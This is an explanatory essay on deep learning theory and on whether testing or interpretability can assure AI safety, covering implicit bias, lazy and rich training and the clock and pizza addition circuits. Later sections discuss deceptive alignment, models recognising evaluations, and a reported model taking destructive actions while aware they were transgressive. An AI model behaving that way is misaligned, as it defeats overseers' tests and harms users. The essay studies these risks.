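Classifiers usually minimise a loss that never reaches zero. For two classes labelled 1 and −1, a common choice is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the output multiplied by the label. Once every m is positive, the model classifies all the training examples correctly, but it can still lower the loss by scaling up its weights. The weights therefore keep growing throughout training, and only their direction can converge.

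Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for a linear classifier, this direction approaches the maximum-margin solution, which makes the smallest m as large as possible for weights of a given length. This happens because each example pulls on the weights with a force of 1/(1 + e^m). If one example has m = 2 and another has m = 6, the first pulls about 48 times as hard. After the weights have doubled, the values of m are 4 and 12, and the ratio is about 2,900. Eventually only the examples with the smallest m have any influence. Later work extended the result to a class of nonlinear networks, although their end point may be only locally optimal.

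The starting weights can matter for a long time before the direction settles. Suppose the model with the larger shape cue starts at (−1, 3) and takes steps of size 0.1. Its first answer for a cow on sand is −6, a firm "camel". The loss on the training photographs falls below 0.01 after about 100 steps, but the answer for a cow on sand changes to "cow" only after about 1,800 steps, when the loss is about 0.0006. A developer watching the loss would see almost no change in between. With the squared error, the model would settle at an answer of −5.2 from the same start, so the choice of loss function determines whether the starting weights have a lasting effect on this model's answer.

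### The staircase in deep linear networks

Adding a layer changes the path of training even if it doesn't let the network compute anything new. For example, a deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. The result is the same as multiplying by a single matrix, but training adjusts each of the matrices rather than adjusting their product directly.

In 2014, Saxe and colleagues derived exactly how such networks change during training. They broke the relation between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each linking one direction in the inputs to one direction in the outputs. The strength s of a pattern measures how strongly those directions go together in the training data. In a table of living things and their properties, the difference between plants and animals would usually be a stronger pattern than the difference between two kinds of finch.

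Suppose a two-layer network carries a pattern with weight u in its first layer and weight v in its second. It has then learned the pattern to a strength a = uv, and the pattern contributes ½(s − a)² to the loss. Gradient descent with very small steps changes u at a rate proportional to v(s − a), and v at a rate proportional to u(s − a). The product a therefore changes at a rate proportional to (u² + v²)(s − a). If u and v start equal they stay equal, which makes u² + v² the same as 2a. This gives

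τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the time scale. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then rapid, and it stops when a reaches s. If a starts at a₀, the network has learned half the pattern at time

(τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

so a pattern with four times the strength takes roughly a quarter of the time. In a one-layer network the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and the network learns the same fraction of every pattern at any given moment. The table uses τ = 1 and starts each pattern at 0.001 in the two-layer network and at 0 in the one-layer network.

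| Strength s | Time to learn half, two layers | Learned by time 2, two layers | Learned by time 2, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | over 99% | 86% |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 1% | 86% |

The two-layer network's loss falls in steps, from 8.53 to about 0.53 when the network learns the strongest pattern, then to about 0.03, then to zero. The last step is barely visible in the loss, even though the weakest pattern may matter a great deal on other kinds of input.

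With enough time, the network learns all three patterns, whatever order it learns them in. The order affects the final solution when training can stop early because the patterns learned so far already fit the data. Take a table with two rows and two columns, in which three entries are known to be 1 and the fourth is missing. Two models can both reach zero loss on the known entries but fill in the missing one differently. A model with a separate weight for each entry, starting from zero, leaves the missing entry at 0. A two-layer linear network with very small starting weights builds up the table one pattern at a time. A table filled with 1s is a single pattern and fits all three known entries, so training stops there and the missing entry ends up close to 1.

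Simon and colleagues call this a greedy low-rank bias, where rank is the number of patterns in use. They report that smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and an explicit penalty on large weights all strengthen it. Saxe's exact solution holds only for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights already aligned with the patterns, and real training meets neither condition. But several groups found in 2019 that nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions before more complex ones, so the order at least seems to hold for them too. Whether a strong pattern is useful depends on the data. If the labels in a set of photographs were linked more strongly to the ground than to shape, a greedy learner would pick up the ground first.

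### Fixed features and learned features

The cow-and-camel model needs only a small change to show why the size of the starting weights matters so much. Replace each weight by a difference of squares,

w₁ = u₁² − v₁² and w₂ = u₂² − v₂²

and start all four new weights at the same value, α. The model's output is zero at the start whatever α is, and it can still represent every pair (w₁, w₂). Woodworth and colleagues analysed models of this type in 2020. With the larger shape cue and very small steps, training ends as follows.

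| Starting value α | Final (w₁, w₂) | Answer for a cow on sand | Growth of u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.300, 0.100) | 0.80 | 1.08 times |
| 0.1 | (0.324, 0.029) | 0.94 | 5.7 times |
| 0.01 | (0.333, 0.001) | 0.997 | 58 times |

When α is 1, the four weights hardly move, and the answer is the same as in the plain linear model. When α is 0.01, they have to grow to many times their initial size. Each weight grows in proportion to its current size, as in the staircase, so the weights on the larger cue grow far more than the others and the model makes almost no use of the ground.

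Researchers call these two ways of training lazy and rich. A network's features are the activity that an input produces in its hidden units. In lazy training, the features stay close to their random initial values, and the network learns only how to combine them. In rich training, the features change to suit the task.

A very wide network can train lazily because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units and the network multiplies each unit's contribution by 1/√10,000, or 0.01. If every unit changes by 0.01, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, although no single unit has changed noticeably. If the network multiplies each contribution by 1/10,000 instead, every unit has to change by about 1 to change the output by 1. The second scaling therefore forces the features to change, however wide the network is.

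Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019) that shows both kinds of training in a single network of ordinary width. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, even though the loss fell.

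Lazy training has an almost complete theory. For squared error and small steps, the trained network's predictions depend only on a measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. Two inputs are similar if small changes to the starting weights change both outputs in the same way. In the example with α = 1, a cow on grass has a similarity of 10 with itself (3 × 3 + 1 × 1) and 8 with a cow on sand (3 × 3 − 1 × 1), up to a constant factor. Dividing 8 by 10 gives 0.8, the answer in the table. Researchers can use this theory to accurately predict the average test error of such networks for any target function, if they know the structure of the inputs.

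However, the theory leaves out the ability to adapt features to the task, which is what makes deep networks effective. Simon and colleagues note that lazy networks lack this ability and so often need more examples than real networks do. The theory may be most clearly useful in fine-tuning, where recent evidence suggests that language models train almost lazily. If so, the features a model learned in pretraining should largely determine how it handles unfamiliar input after fine-tuning. This would fit RoBERTa's advantage over BERT on the word-overlap pairs.

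### How the step size excludes sharp solutions

The calculations above mostly assume very small steps. Larger steps add a selection effect of their own, which a loss of ½hw² is enough to show. Its slope is hw, so a step of size η takes w to (1 − ηh)w. The weight approaches zero only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires

h < 2/η

With a step size of 0.1, the limit on the curvature h is 20. At h = 19, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so the error shrinks towards zero, while at h = 21, each step multiplies it by −1.1, so it grows.

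In the model that outputs abx and should give 1 at x = 1, all weights with ab = 1 compute the same function. The sharpness of such a solution, meaning the greatest curvature of the loss there, is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). With very small steps, a² − b² stays constant during training, so training that starts at (10, 0) ends close to (10, 0.1). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent cannot settle there, and it either reaches a flatter solution or fails to converge.

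Real networks behave in a related way. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks train on the whole dataset at each step, their sharpness usually rises to about 2/η and then stays close to that value. In 2025 they showed that gradient descent with tiny steps plus a penalty on curvature closely models the whole path of several optimisers. This may help explain why Lau and colleagues' image classifiers ended at different solutions when trained with larger steps, though sharpness and the LLC measure different things. Simon and colleagues say that no one yet knows why the penalty sometimes improves generalisation.

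### Learning mechanics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a single science, which they propose to call learning mechanics, by analogy with classical and statistical mechanics. It would describe how gradients move a network through weight space, much as physics describes how forces move an object through space. It would predict averages and other summary quantities, such as test loss, sharpness and the overall arrangement of internal representations, rather than the value of each weight.

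Simon and colleagues base their case on five lines of research. Two are exactly solvable models, such as the deep linear staircase, and limits of infinite size, such as the two kinds of wide network. A third is a set of simple laws that researchers found by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, in which test loss falls as a power of the amount of data or computation, or of the number of weights. If the exponent for network size were −0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 21%. No existing theory can reliably predict the exponents.

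The fourth line of research studies the settings that developers choose before training, such as step size and width. Its main product is µP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's starting weights and step sizes as it gets wider, so that its features change at about the same rate at any width. The best step size then stays nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small model and use it on a large one.

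The fifth is evidence that networks with different architectures learn similar things. In a 2024 study, image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures when given the same random noise. This counts against a strong form of the path view, since networks with different architectures must follow different paths. Similar internal representations are weaker evidence, because a 2026 study cited by Simon and colleagues found that how similar they appear depends heavily on the measure used.

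Many theorists also assume that a finite network is a noisy approximation to an infinite one, an idea that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. In the infinite-width limit where features change during training, the network's output starts at zero for every input, and the units evolve as one large population in which individual random weights average out. Differences between networks trained from different random seeds should therefore shrink as the networks get wider. The image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues compared do not clearly show this, since copies of the larger classifier varied less on some stress tests but more on others.

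Simon and colleagues list the central question of this debate as an open problem, namely whether deep learning minimises some precise measure of complexity among the functions that fit the training data. They write that theorists have so far answered it only in very specific settings, so the paper claims less on this question than its title might suggest.

Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics and mechanistic interpretability, the study of the features and circuits inside trained networks, to help each other. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Interpretability researchers often assume that features correspond to directions in a network's internal activity, that circuits occupy identifiable parts of it, and that each one matters for only a few inputs. A theory of training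 might show when these assumptions hold and why particular circuits form. Interpretability supplies phenomena for the theory to explain, such as induction heads, which have already prompted several mathematical models. Simon and colleagues accept that a mathematical theory of training would be too low-level to settle by itself what a network's features mean.

### Criticism and replies

*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that there will be some theory of deep learning but disputes how useful or broad it will be. The reviewer argues that theorists have mostly used learning mechanics to explain facts people already knew. The exception is µP, but the reviewer thinks one could derive such rules by experiment or from a toy model.

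Simon and colleagues answered an earlier form of this objection in their paper. They do not expect a theory of a whole language model soon, and point instead to theories of its parts, which have contributed to hyperparameter scaling, new optimisers and methods for tracing a model's outputs back to its training data. The two sides also disagree about whether such theories are useful for production-scale language models. Simon's company, Imbue, says in its announcement of the paper that developers now use µP to train such models. The reviewer reports hearing from engineers that academic theories of this kind are no use for them. Neither gives details that would settle the question.

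A more serious objection for anyone worried about a particular AI system is that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network", and so would not help in auditing one. The paper and the *Quick Paper Review* disagree less on this than their tone suggests. Simon and colleagues say that the theory should not aim to describe everything, and they leave the study of particular mechanisms to interpretability. The reviewer complains that a theory with such modest aims does not deserve the description in the paper's title.

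The argument continued in the comments on *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, the same critic's essay about the random-label experiments of 2016. Dmitry Vaintrob, who works on theories of this kind, defended such theories by comparing them to physics before the Second World War, which could not yet fully explain the sun but had the right tools to build on. The critic replied that physicists already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, whereas deep learning has scaling laws and some rough limits but no comparable account of its basic mechanism. The critic favoured more research on theory, but thought that learning mechanics had lowered its ambitions so far that it was uninteresting.

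Vaintrob's best evidence was his report that the theory of wide networks with changing features reproduces the method trained networks use for modular addition, while the theory of lazy networks does not. If this holds for other tasks, a theory of training could help predict which algorithm a network learns, as well as how low its loss will be. Days later, the critic conceded in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* that they had greatly underestimated how interesting parts of the work on infinite width and depth were.

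Predicting only averages is a particular weakness when several solutions have equal loss. With some mixtures of training data, Qin and colleagues' networks settled at either 100% or 0% on the questions that separated the two grammatical rules. A theory that correctly predicted an average of 50% would describe none of these runs. A theory of training can predict more than averages, and in the linear model above the same calculation gives the share of seeds that answer "camel". But that calculation requires the sizes of the two cues, and in a deep network the relevant sizes are those in its internal representation, which changes during rich training. No one yet has a general way to measure them, and Simon and colleagues still list even the definition of a feature as an open problem.

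## The view that the learned algorithm must be studied, and the reply that testing is enough

Theories of training rarely show which algorithm a particular network has learned, so interpretability researchers try to find out by examining the trained network's internal parts. Critics reply that thorough testing is enough, or that large networks are too complicated to understand this way. One of the most complete analyses of this kind is of a small network that learned to add.

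### A network that adds on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed point, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of late improvement, called grokking, in 2022.

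Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds:

1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. It combines the points for a and b using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine. This adds the two angles.
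3. It gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

Adding a full turn to an angle does not change its cosine, so the network needs no separate step for wrapping round. With a single frequency, the right answer would score 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

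Wave patterns in the weights could be incidental, so the team altered the network to test whether it used them. Replacing 433 of its 512 hidden units with formulas built from sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing all the other frequencies lowered it by 70%. When the team blocked the ten internal directions that carry the sine and cosine of each of the five frequencies to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving every answer equal probability. These results are strong evidence that the network depends on this method and little else.

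### What changed before the test score did

Knowing the algorithm let the team track it during training with two new measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the outputs. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five should barely affect them.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
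|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The rise in excluded loss during the middle stage means that the network was increasingly relying on the trigonometric method, even for pairs it had memorised. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. The trigonometric circuit fits the data with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay pushes the network towards it, and in the last stage the network loses its memorised answers. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Some researchers explain the switch by the LLC instead of the size of the weights.

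A developer watching only the loss and accuracy would have seen almost no change for 8,000 epochs while the circuit formed. But both new measures use the frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have computed them during those epochs. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when such a switch will happen. An ordinary test on held-back pairs also distinguishes the memorising network from the one that adds, so in this case looking inside the network explained a difference that testing could already detect.

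### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that networks trained on the same sums, modulo 59, can learn different methods. They called the method described above the "clock" because it adds angles. The clock has to multiply the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. When the team fixed the attention so that it treated all positions equally, the network learned a different method, which they called the "pizza".

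The pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers. On a 12-hour clock face, 6 and 7 sit at 180° and 210°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 195°. The numbers 10 and 3 sit at 300° and 90°, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, 15°. Doubling either angle and removing any full turns gives 30°, or one o'clock, which is the correct answer to both sums. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. To find the right slice, a network needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units compute easily.

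The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock face, and so is the midpoint of 9 and 3, although the sums are 2 and 0. The formulas for the scores show the same weakness:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. The network compensates by using several circles that place the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another.

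Both networks reached 100% accuracy, but Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart by removing some of the circles in which the networks arranged their numbers. With three circles left, the clock network still got every sum right and the pizza network got 91.4% right. With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% right. Changing the strength of the attention or the width of the network could change which method it learned, even though the task stayed the same. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task arranged their numbers in clean circles, and the team left the other methods for later study.

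These results make it harder to judge networks by their mechanisms, because a difference in mechanism may or may not have consequences. Like the two ways of checking nested brackets, perfectly accurate clock and pizza networks give the same answer on every input, in this case all 3,481 pairs of numbers modulo 59. The difference would still matter to someone who planned to compress the networks, since the pizza network loses accuracy sooner.

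Researchers also disagree about whether the clock and pizza mechanisms are different. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined groups of hidden units that share a frequency, including units in the clock network and the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to these units formed the flat disc that the pizza method predicts, and two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation. Hundreds of further networks gave nearly the same result with either kind of attention. The team concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

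*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats both methods as versions of one more abstract algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In a network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and a few frequencies together leave only one.

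This dispute is partly about how finely to describe an algorithm, and networks can share a first step while their final scores differ. But the claim that the clock does not arise in practice directly contradicts the earlier reading of these networks. The challenge came two and a half years after the original account and concerned small networks, with one layer and 59 possible inputs in each position. Audits of a large model's internal structure will probably also produce some confident readings that are wrong.

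### From data to structure to behaviour

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give the most explicit argument that developers must look inside anyway. It can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training data shape a network's internal structure.
2. That structure determines how the network generalises.
3. Networks with equal training performance can differ in structure, and so behave differently on new inputs.
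4. Therefore, testing alone cannot assure the safety of widely used, generally intelligent systems, and aligning them requires an understanding of how data shape structure and how structure determines generalisation.

The third premise has the best support, including the evidence from the 100 BERTs.

There is good evidence for the first premise too, though data are not the only influence. Qin and colleagues changed the grammatical rule their networks learned by changing the data, but Zhong and colleagues changed the method their networks used for addition by changing the attention. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) argues that data matter more than architecture, because one architecture gives completely different models when trained on different data, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations. If Moisescu-Pareja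 and colleagues are right, modular addition is an example of this similarity across architectures.

The argument needs its second premise to mean that structure people can identify, such as features and circuits, is enough to predict what a network will do on inputs nobody has tried. This is a stronger claim than the premise makes if structure means everything inside the network, in which case it is hard to deny. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the link between algorithms and generalisation as their position and say that it still needs mathematical clarification. They also expect learned programs to be untidy, often more like collections of partial programs and rules of thumb than a single clean algorithm. The addition network is therefore a favourable case, and only studies that predict behaviour from internal structure can show whether the premise holds more widely.

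The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that developers cannot test every kind of input that matters. They can for addition modulo 113, because a computer can check all 12,769 pairs in moments. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so any test covers only a small sample. Even then, developers have options besides understanding the network, such as restricting what the system is allowed to do or having other systems check its actions.

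### The case for testing

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning reached its present abilities with essentially no theory of how structure relates to generalisation. They also describe fine-tuning and human feedback as surprisingly effective at turning text predictors into assistants. A defender of testing can add that tests revealed the failures described so far. The HANS sentences exposed BERT's word-overlap shortcut without any study of its internals, and the string ")(" is enough to distinguish a model that only counts brackets from one that checks nesting. Once testers find a failure, developers can add examples of it to the training data and test again. On this view, only bad behaviour matters, and a hidden difference that never affects behaviour is harmless, as with the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms for modular addition.

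Testing also gives a guarantee that does not depend on the algorithm, and no analysis of a large network's circuits offers one as definite. If a system passes all n tests drawn at random from the situations in which people will use it, then with 95% confidence its failure rate is below about 3/n, or three in a million after a million tests.

This guarantee has two weaknesses. Rare failures still add up, since a service answering a billion requests a day could fail 3,000 times a day and stay within the limit. The more serious weakness is that the tests have to resemble real use. HANS tests for a shortcut that researchers already suspected, but testers cannot write a targeted test for a failure that nobody has thought of. Random tests do not help if the situations change after release, or if the system can tell a test from real use.

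The last possibility, deceptive alignment, worries safety researchers most. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training and testing because this serves some other aim, and it behaves differently once circumstances change. More tests of the same kind would only produce more good behaviour. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust against deceptive alignment, and that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss.

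Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer the case for testing with a comparison to steam engines. Engineers improved early engines by trial and error, but accidents became a problem as pressures and temperatures rose, and engineers came to need thermodynamics to make the engines safe. In Hoogland's more detailed account, a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich in 1817 and killed ten people. A parliamentary committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests and wrought iron instead of cast iron, decades before thermodynamics was developed.

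The full story supports testing at least as well as it supports theory. The committee's remedies were practical, and pressure testing is itself a behavioural test. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues would have to show how much of the later improvement in safety came from thermodynamics, which the story does not establish. Their other example, the nuclear reactor, is better, because engineers could not run one safely without nuclear physics. But engineers use that physics to design reactors, and nobody designs the algorithm a network learns.

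The comparison with boilers helps the case for studying the learned algorithm in two other ways. A model may behave differently because it is being tested, which a boiler cannot do. Each boiler explosion also did limited damage, so people could learn from it. Learning from failures would not be acceptable if one failure of a powerful AI system could cause irreversible harm.

### The case that networks are too complex

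Other critics may accept that testing has limits but doubt that interpretability can make up for them. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that years of effort have failed to give insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a flawed assumption at the foundation of the field. They point out that Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving less priority to its work on mechanistic interpretability. DeepMind had been pursuing sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of them active at once.

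Scale makes learned algorithms hard to study. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied has about 226,000 weights, judging by its published dimensions, and they say that analysing it took a great deal of manual effort. A language model with 226 billion weights would be a million times larger. Automation might solve the problem of size, but a language model may also have no short explanation. The addition network has one because addition has a simple rule. Much of what a language model learns is isolated facts that cannot be compressed, so a complete account of the model might be almost as long as the list of its weights.

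Even a complete account of the learned algorithm might not let anyone predict what the system will do. Someone who knows every rule of a computer program may still have to run it to find out its output. An AI agent also responds to events that its own actions helped to cause, so predicting its behaviour could require simulating its surroundings as well. In that case, the quickest way to find out what it would do might be to test it.

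Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that sparse autoencoders have found rich, interpretable structure in large language models. They add that larger models could be easier to interpret if they converge on simpler, shared representations. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 that the inside of a star seems less accessible than any other region of the universe, and then explained how physics could still study it.

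Work on modular multiplication gives this reply some support. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained to multiply seemed to use every frequency at once, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to a method of analysis suited to addition. Modulo 7, for example, the numbers 1 to 6 are all powers of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. Multiplying numbers is therefore the same as adding exponents. When the analysis takes this into account, it shows only a few frequencies, and the network's method becomes readable. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, also used the trigonometric method after being trained to add numbers presented as pictures. A network that looks unintelligible may just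 need a different method of analysis. However, both of these tasks have exact rules that people knew in advance, and the critics are mainly concerned with behaviour that has no such rules.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be out of reach. Finding some interpretable features does not show that anyone can find enough of them. If understanding is both necessary and unattainable, developers cannot be confident in such systems however much they test them, which is why some critics favour guardrails and policy.

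### What developers report before a release

Both sides of the dispute so far have assumed that interpretability has to explain a whole network. In recent safety reports, Anthropic uses it for narrower questions, such as whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic counts how often a model mentions this, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did so less often than its predecessor. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's warning that this result is "confounded", because internal and external analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. The behavioural measure alone would therefore have been falsely reassuring, though it is unclear from the warning how much of the evidence came from the internal analysis and how much from outside evaluators. Anthropic and thezvi both thought the effect on the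 test results was small.

In its June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it carried them out. This evidence concerns why the model acted this way rather than whether it did, and it could affect the remedy, since a model that doesn't represent an action as forbidden may need different training from one that does and acts anyway. The claim rests on Anthropic's own interpretation of the internal activity, and the clock and pizza dispute is a reason for outside researchers to check such interpretations.

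Neither statement describes a dangerous behaviour that internal analysis found and testing had missed. But internal access can improve the tests. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated its behavioural audits while suppressing the internal activity that represents being in an evaluation. If a model behaves worse with that activity suppressed, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test, although the suppression can also disrupt the model in other ways. Developers can run this check without fully understanding the model's algorithm, as long as they have correctly identified the activity to suppress.

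## Whether basin volume or the training path chooses the solution

Gradient descent and Bayesian learning favour the same solution in some simple models but not in others, so only experiments can show whether basin volume or the training path chooses the solution in real networks. A function's volume share is the fraction of random weight settings that compute it, among those that fit the training data. Its run share is the fraction of training runs, over many seeds, that end at it. If volume decides, the two shares should match, and the run share should stay the same when developers change the optimiser, the batch size or the order of the examples. If the path decides, such changes should shift the run shares even though every run fits the data equally well.

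Variation between seeds is consistent with both explanations. If two rules each filled half the volume, random sampling would also produce each of them half the time. The variation would count against the volume explanation only if the share of runs that learned each rule differed from that rule's share of the volume.

The comparison also depends on the distribution from which the random weights are drawn. In the earlier table, three entries are known to be 1 and the fourth is missing. If a very wide two-layer linear network has random weights that produce entries of ordinary size, each entry is a sum of many random products, and the four are almost independent. Drawing random networks until one fits the three known entries therefore gives a fourth entry that varies around 0. Gradient descent starting from the same weights gives the same spread, because a network this wide can correct three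 entries without changing the fourth. If the starting weights are very small, however, gradient descent sets the fourth entry to 1.

An experimenter who compared random sampling at ordinary weight sizes with gradient descent from tiny weights would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to the training path. Random sampling from tiny weights would also favour 1, because every other way of completing the table needs larger weights, though it would take too long to fit the data in practice. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues, 2025) studies both procedures in models of this type.

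### A million training runs

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues made the best-known early comparison in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They stopped each run as soon as the network got every training image right, then recorded its answers on 100 test images and treated this list of answers as the function it had learned. They did this a million times, starting from new random weights each time.

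Random sampling would never find weights that fit 10,000 images, so the team estimated the Bayesian probabilities with a Gaussian process, which describes random networks in the limit of infinite width. There are about 10³⁰ possible lists of 100 answers, of which only 166,751 contain three errors or fewer. Training and the Gaussian process both produced mostly lists from this small set. On average, the trained networks made 1.88 errors and the Gaussian process made 1.61. The same few tens of lists accounted for 90% of the probability under each method. The lists that both methods found covered 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian probability.

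The two sets of probabilities were also correlated for other optimisers, for networks that classified clothing photographs and for one that classified film reviews. Mingard and colleagues concluded that gradient descent is not the main source of inductive bias. They argue that basin volumes differ by so many orders of magnitude that almost any search will reach the largest basins first.

Training settings still affected test error when training error was equal. With the Adam optimiser and a different loss, the average test error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images and 2.67% for batches of 512. Taking steps four times as large with the bigger batches reduced the error to 2.14%. The team calls such effects second-order, which is fair compared with a random labelling that makes 50 errors, but a doubling of the error rate still matters to a developer choosing a batch size.

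The agreement weakened sharply when the team replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The trained networks had an average error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The lists that both methods found still covered 99.3% of the Bayesian probability but only 24.3% of the training runs. Noisy labels make the differences in volume smaller, so other influences on training have a more visible effect. The same could happen with clean data if two rules that fit it have similar volumes, as the counting and nesting rules for brackets might.

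This experiment could not detect a difference between such rules, because its test images came from the training distribution. For example, a network that counts brackets and one that checks nesting would give identical answers on such a test. Networks this wide may also train almost lazily, in which case gradient descent would resemble random sampling for the same reason as in the two-by-two table.

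### Training by guesswork

In 2022, Chiang and colleagues trained small networks by random search, without using gradients. In the simplest version, Guess and Check, a computer draws random weights until one setting classifies every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues found that networks trained this way generalised well if their training loss was low enough, and proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that solutions that generalise well take up more of weight space than those that don't.

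Guess and Check is practical only for tiny datasets. A function that answers at random has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of fitting n yes-or-no labels, or about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 examples. With ten classes, the chance is 1 in 10ⁿ.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison on two-class problems with up to 32 training examples. They trained with a fixed step size and without the usual aids to generalisation, and kept only networks with no training errors. The networks found by guessing generalised worse than those found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Making the networks wider improved generalisation with SGD but not with guessing. Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier result to how Chiang and colleagues initialised their networks and normalised the loss.

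Whether random search works also depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) reproduced Chiang's results with a different loss function, but could not reproduce them with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions. They conclude that the bias comes from how weights translate into functions rather than from the loss. This explains why random search can work, but leaves open whether gradient descent adds another bias.

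### Counting networks by their accuracy

Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method from physics for counting states too rare to find by guessing. They estimated how many weight settings combine a low training loss with each level of test performance. In many of their models, most low-loss settings did at least as well on the test as those found by carefully tuned SGD, although in one case the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough. Their findings support the volume hypothesis, whereas Peleg and Hein's result counts against it.

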